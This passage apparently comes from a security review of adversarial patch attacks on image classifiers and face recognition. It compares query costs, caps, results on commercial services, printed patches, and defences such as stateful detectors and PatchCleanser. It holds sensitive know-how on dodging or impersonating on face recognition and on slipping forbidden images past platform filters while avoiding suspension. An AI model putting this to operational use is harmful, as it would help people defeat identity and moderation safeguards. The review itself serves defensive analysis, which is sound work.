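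Query limits and prices differ widely between services. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the limit for Google's Cloud Vision service as 1,800 queries a minute per user and the price as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, though Google may have changed both since. On those terms, sending the three million pictures needed for one universal Patch-RS patch would take 28 hours and cost $4,500. The same search would take 104 days on the free tier of Microsoft's face service, mentioned earlier.

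### A cap of 1,000 queries a day

The table shows how long several attacks would take if a service limited each customer to 1,000 pictures a day, and what they would cost at Google's 2019 price. The face attacks are dodging attacks on FaceNet, and their query counts are averages over successful attempts.

| Attack | Queries | Time under the cap | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer-only patch | 0 | None | $0 |
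| Small-space search, one face | 11 | Same day | $0.02 |
| Seeded search, one face | 834 | Same day | $1.25 |
| Pixel search from a random start, one face | 1,972 | 2 days | $2.96 |
| Targeted Patch-RS, one picture (median) | 14,407 | 15 days | $21.61 |
| HardBeat, one pair of classes | 50,000 | 50 days | $75 |
| Universal Patch-RS, as the paper counts queries | 100,000 | 100 days | $150 |
| Universal Patch-RS, counting every picture | 3,000,000 | Over 8 years | $4,500 |

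The price of queries alone would stop very few of these attacks. The query cap makes the universal searches impractical, slows the image-specific pixel searches and barely affects the small-space search.

The difference is larger when failed attempts are included. The small-space search uses about 20 queries for each face on which it fools FaceNet, so the cap allows about 50 faces a day. The pixel search from a random start uses at least 3,000 queries, or three days, per face. For impersonation on CosFace50, the harder model, the small-space search succeeds on about two faces a day, while the pixel search needs about eight days for one.

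A daily query cap delays a search without ending it, because the attacker can save the best patch and continue the next day. The delay matters most if the owner replaces the model before the search finishes, which is much more likely during a 100-day search than a two-day one. Seeding would therefore help most with universal patches, where halving the number of queries would save 50 days, but nobody has measured how many queries it saves there. For a single face, it saves about a day.

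### Results on commercial services

Three of the attacks described earlier have results on commercial services.

| Attack and year | Service | Goal | Answers from the service | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-space search, 2022 | Tencent face recognition | Dodging | Scores | 46 | 52.19% |
| Small-space search, 2022 | Tencent face recognition | Impersonation | Scores | 91 | 37.56% |
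| HardBeat, 2023 | Microsoft Azure | Targeted, one patch per class pair | Labels | 240 | 74% |
| HardBeat, 2023 | Clarifai | Targeted, one patch per class pair | Labels | 240 | 74% |
| BASES, 2022 | Google Cloud Vision | Untargeted, faint whole-image change | Ranked labels | 2.9 | 91% |

Wei and colleagues' attack did worse on Tencent's service than on any of their four open models, where dodging succeeded 62.50% to 96.65% of the time. They attribute the drop to protective measures such as image compression. The reported query counts again cover only successful attempts. If failed attempts are counted at the 250-query limit, the attack used about 275 queries per fooled face for dodging and 507 for impersonation.

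Dodging success also depended on the surrogates. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, dodging succeeded on 10.37% of faces. The best single surrogate, ArcFace50, raised this to 38.20%, and using all four raised it to 52.19%.

GenAP did better at dodging on Face++ and Aliyun without any queries, so these results don't show that queries beat transfer on commercial services. However, those two services only checked whether two photos showed the same person, while Tencent's identified one person out of thousands.

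HardBeat's target models were less like commercial products. Tao and colleagues uploaded a public set of house-number photos to Azure and Clarifai, trained a private digit classifier on each service, and attacked those two models. The attack used ten pictures, which allows 24 trial patches if each patch is tested once on every picture.

The 74% averages cover ten pairs of digits on each service. All of these pairs passed 50%, whereas only 34 of 90 pairs did on one of the researchers' own house-number models, even with 50,000 queries, so the ten pairs were probably easier than average. A label-only attack from an earlier paper, adapted to patches, reached 60% on Azure and 53% on Clarifai with the same budget, so some of the success comes from the task.

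BASES has the highest result in the table, but it is the least relevant to patches because the attack changes the whole image. Cai and colleagues tested 100 images and counted any change of the top label as a success. Google's labels range from general objects to animal species, so a change from "dog" to "mammal" would count. The earlier attack TREMBA needed 8 queries per image in a similar test.

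Cai and colleagues argue that legitimate users of many real systems can't send many queries, so they limited the baseline attacks to 500 queries. The papers that introduced those attacks had allowed 10,000 for TREMBA and 50,000 for GFCS.

### When every trial is a printed patch

Wei and colleagues also printed their patches, filmed people wearing them and measured the share of video frames in which the attack worked. The people faced the camera and moved only slightly.

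| Victim | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100.00% | 83.33% |
| ArcFace34 | 75.29% | 65.08% |
| CosFace50 | 61.95% | 46.71% |
| Tencent's service | 33.16% | 25.23% |

These rates apply to patches that had already worked as digital files. If the digital and printed results are independent, an arbitrary person would dodge the commercial service in about 17% of frames (0.52 × 0.33).

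Someone trying to avoid recognition has to succeed in nearly every frame, but at a 33.16% success rate the service still recognises the wearer in about two frames out of three. An impersonator may need only one accepted frame, so a 25.23% success rate could be more serious for a door that unlocks at the first match.

Viewing conditions and patch position also affect success rates. When the wearers turned their heads 45 degrees to the side, dodging on FaceNet fell from 100% to 36.36%. Different lighting cut impersonation from 83.33% to 41.38% but barely affected dodging. In a digital test on ArcFace50, moving the patch by five pixels lowered dodging from 72.09% to 53.11%.

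In all these trials, the search ran on digital images and the patch was printed afterwards. An attacker who can reach the victim only through its camera has to test each candidate physically. If each physical trial takes ten minutes, the 11 trials of a small-space search would take about two hours. The 834 trials of a seeded search would take 139 hours, or more than three working weeks, and the 1,972 trials of a pixel search would take about eight working weeks.

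Even these estimates are optimistic, because the victim's response changes from frame to frame. This noise could hide a slight improvement in the patch unless the attacker repeated each trial. An attacker in this position would do better to train patches on surrogates, print a few and try each one.

### Using a surrogate when the victim returns only labels

The label-only attacks that need tens of thousands of queries usually don't use a surrogate model. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) tested how much a surrogate helps at budgets of 100 to 1,000 queries. Their attack, SQBA, is untargeted and makes faint changes to the whole image.

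1. Alter the picture so that it fools the surrogate.
2. Move the result back towards the original picture, using the victim's labels to stop just before the label becomes correct again.
3. Compute the surrogate's gradient at several points between the original and altered pictures. Choose the direction that gives a wrong label with the smallest total change, and take a step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. When the surrogate's directions allow only tiny steps, switch to estimating directions from random changes, as query-only attacks do.

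The table gives success rates for SQBA with the better of its two surrogates and for the best query-only attack at each query budget. The first two victim models classify CIFAR-10 images, and the other two classify ImageNet images. An attack succeeds if the model mislabels the image and the norm of the perturbation is at most 10% of the image's norm.

| Victim | 100 queries: query-only / SQBA | 250 queries: query-only / SQBA | 1,000 queries: query-only / SQBA |
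|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8.5% / 38.4% | 10.5% / 52.1% | 60.5% / 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 26.8% / 72.0% | 32.0% / 83.6% | 85.6% / 97.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 5.5% / 33.8% | 7.5% / 38.2% | 24.6% / 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 11.4% / 65.5% | 13.6% / 69.2% | 40.8% / 80.9% |

On three of the four victim models, SQBA succeeded about five times as often as the best query-only attack at 100 and 250 queries. By 1,000 queries, the ratio had fallen to between 1.1 and 2.2, so the surrogate helps most when the attacker has few queries.

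An attack's success also depends on how it uses the surrogate. Biased-BA, an older label-only attack that takes directions from a surrogate, fooled VGG-16 on 6.3% of images within 100 queries, a lower rate than the best attack without a surrogate. Park and colleagues started Biased-BA from random noise, which may explain part of the gap.

SQBA's lead at 100 queries may come mostly from its first step. On VGG-16, it gained only 15 points between 100 and 1,000 queries. The comparison doesn't include a transfer-only attack, so it doesn't show how many of the pictures altered on the surrogate would have worked without any queries.

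SQBA's advantage was small on models trained to resist attacks. At 1,000 queries, it fooled the hardened ResNet-18 on 22.5% of pictures, compared with 22.1% for the best query-only attack. On the hardened MobileNet-V2, the rates were 31.9% and 27.6%. The surrogates were ordinary models, and a resistant surrogate might have done better, as it did for Suya and colleagues.

### When some queries cost more than others

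A cap treats all queries alike, but a service may react more strongly to some than to others. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider an attacker who tries to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter on a social network. Each time the filter recognises the picture, the account moves closer to suspension. They write the total cost as

total cost = c * (number of flagged queries) + (number of other queries)

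where c says how many ordinary queries one flagged query is worth. Most attacks assume that c is 1.

X, for example, allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after about five to ten violations. If an account is suspended after ten violations and the attacker opens a new one on reaching either limit, a flagged post uses up a tenth of an account and an ordinary post uses up 1/2,400, so c, the ratio of the two, is 240. About half the queries of a typical label-only attack get flagged, so the account would be suspended after about 20 posts.

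Attackers can also use up many accounts on queries that aren't flagged. Earlier attacks aimed only to reduce flagged queries and could send about a million others for every 100 flagged. The 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the million others about 400. Salmani and colleagues minimise the combined total for any value of c and report improvements of up to 40% in some settings. Their attacks make faint changes and use only labels, so the improvements may not carry over to patches.

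Failed queries also matter in face recognition, where each failed impersonation is suspicious. The small-space search averages 27 queries per successful impersonation on FaceNet, and nearly all of them fail. A lock that blocks a person after five failed attempts would end most of these searches. The search tries five surrogate-trained patches before its first update, so the lock would leave the attacker only those five attempts. A limit on failures can therefore work at a much lower number than any practical cap on total queries.

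### Detecting a run of similar queries

A service can also look for attacks in the queries it receives. Most query attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers seldom do. Chen and colleagues built a detector based on this difference.

For each account, the service stores a summary of every recent query. A small neural network summarizes each picture as 256 numbers, and similar pictures get similar numbers, even after a slight rotation or a change of brightness. When a new query arrives, the detector averages its distances to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can cancel the account. The summaries take up little storage, about 5.5 gigabytes for a customer who sent queries for 100 hours at the maximum rate allowed in 2019.

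Chen and colleagues measured the detector by how many times it caught an attack before the attack succeeded, because the attacker would need a new account after each detection. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, and all the attacks made faint changes to the images.

| Attack | Goal | Success | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, gradient estimation | Targeted | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
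| Boundary attack | Targeted | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Surrogate hybrid | Untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison and clears its records after each detection, so it can catch at most one query in 51. Its detection rate on the first two attacks is almost exactly that.

The hybrid attack trains a small surrogate on the victim's labels for pictures near the original, then attacks the surrogate and tests the result on the victim. It triggered one detection per 100 queries, half the rate of the other two attacks. Chen and colleagues saw this as a sign that surrogates might make query attacks harder to notice. But the hybrid failed on 86% of pictures. If each failure also triggered 82 detections, the attacker would need about 590 accounts for each success, twice as many as with the boundary attack, even though the hybrid's goal was easier.

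This hybrid also differs from those in earlier sections, which start with surrogates trained elsewhere. A small-space search that succeeds after 11 or 27 queries ends before the detector has enough queries to compare. Comparing with fewer neighbours would allow earlier detection, but the service would then need a lower threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures but acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures a day would trigger about one false alarm daily. Customers who upload frames from a fixed camera would probably trigger many more, because successive frames look alike. Later attacks have defeated detectors of this kind. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the 2022 detector Blacklight flagged only 0.2% of the queries from one such attack, HardBeat.

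### Caps, hidden scores and scarce surrogates

A query cap works best against attackers without surrogates. It can also stop an attacker from building a surrogate by copying the victim model. DiSGUIDE, the copying method mentioned earlier, would take at least 11 years at 1,000 queries a day. A cap does nothing to stop attackers from using good public surrogates. A low cap inconveniences customers who have many images to process.

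Hiding the scores also hurts query-only attackers most, since they have nothing else to guide the search. SQBA, by contrast, did well on ordinary models using labels and a surrogate. The small-space search might lose little on FaceNet, where it usually succeeds before the scores have guided it much, but it would probably lose more on models that are harder to attack. Legitimate customers would lose the scores too, and some need them to decide when to trust a match.

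Surrogates matter to both kinds of attack that still work under a query cap, transfer-only attacks and those that search a small space. A company can't withdraw other people's models, but it can avoid building its product on a public network or releasing a smaller version of the product. The results on Tencent's service suggest this could help, since dodging succeeded far less often with one badly matched surrogate than with all four. The benefit would shrink if attackers later found a closely matched surrogate.

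Defenders can also make the model itself harder to fool by transfer. Chen and colleagues combined their detector with a model trained on attacks made on other models. The success rate of one simple untargeted transfer attack fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. Hardening reduced accuracy more for the ResNet-18 in the SQBA tests, from 93.07% to 67.24%.

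In the one face test available, retraining models on patches made against them did little to protect them. When Wei and colleagues did this, the success rate of dodging attacks on FaceNet fell only from 96.65% to 93.96%. They think the retrained models didn't learn a general defence because the patches can appear almost anywhere on the face outside the main features.

### Defences that act on the patch

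Some defences look for the patch in each image, so they work the same way however many queries the attacker used to make it. Wei and colleagues tested three that try to locate the patch and then blank it out, smooth it or repair the image. The strongest lowered the dodging success rate from 72.09% to 46.10% on ArcFace50 but only to 81.71% on FaceNet, where the other two barely changed it. Wei and colleagues suggest that these defences rely on one small region dominating the decision, whereas face recognition uses several regions.

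Tao and colleagues tested SentiNet, a defence that detects patches by cutting out the region that most influences the model's answer and pasting it into other pictures to see whether their labels change. Its creators had reported a detection rate of 98.5% for universal patches made with full access to the model. On HardBeat's patches, its accuracy was 50.53%, no better than guessing if half the test pictures carried a patch. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that a patch made by queries is less strongly tied to the target class. A defence tested only on white-box patches may therefore seem more effective than it is.

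A certified defence can go further than detection by guaranteeing, for some images, that no patch up to a given size will change the model's prediction, wherever the patch is placed. The guarantee holds whether the attacker uses surrogate models, queries or both.

PatchCleanser (2022) aims to guarantee a correct answer even when the picture contains an adversarial patch. It covers part of the picture with a mask, moves the mask over every position and compares the model's answers. If the answers differ, it adds a second mask. The guarantee holds when the model still answers correctly under every pair of masks, because one of the masks will then hide the patch while leaving enough of the picture visible for a correct answer.

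Tao and colleagues found that PatchCleanser could guarantee the answer for 0.17% of CIFAR-10 images and for none of the house-number images. They attribute this to the patch's size, because the mask must cover the patch and large masks also hide the object. Two masks, each large enough to cover HardBeat's patch, hide at least 9.6% of the image.

Masks against the universal patches of Croce and colleagues would need to hide nearly the same share of the image. Against their 20 by 20 image-specific patches, two masks would hide as little as 1.6%. Certification is therefore probably more practical against small patches than against the large ones that universal attacks have needed.
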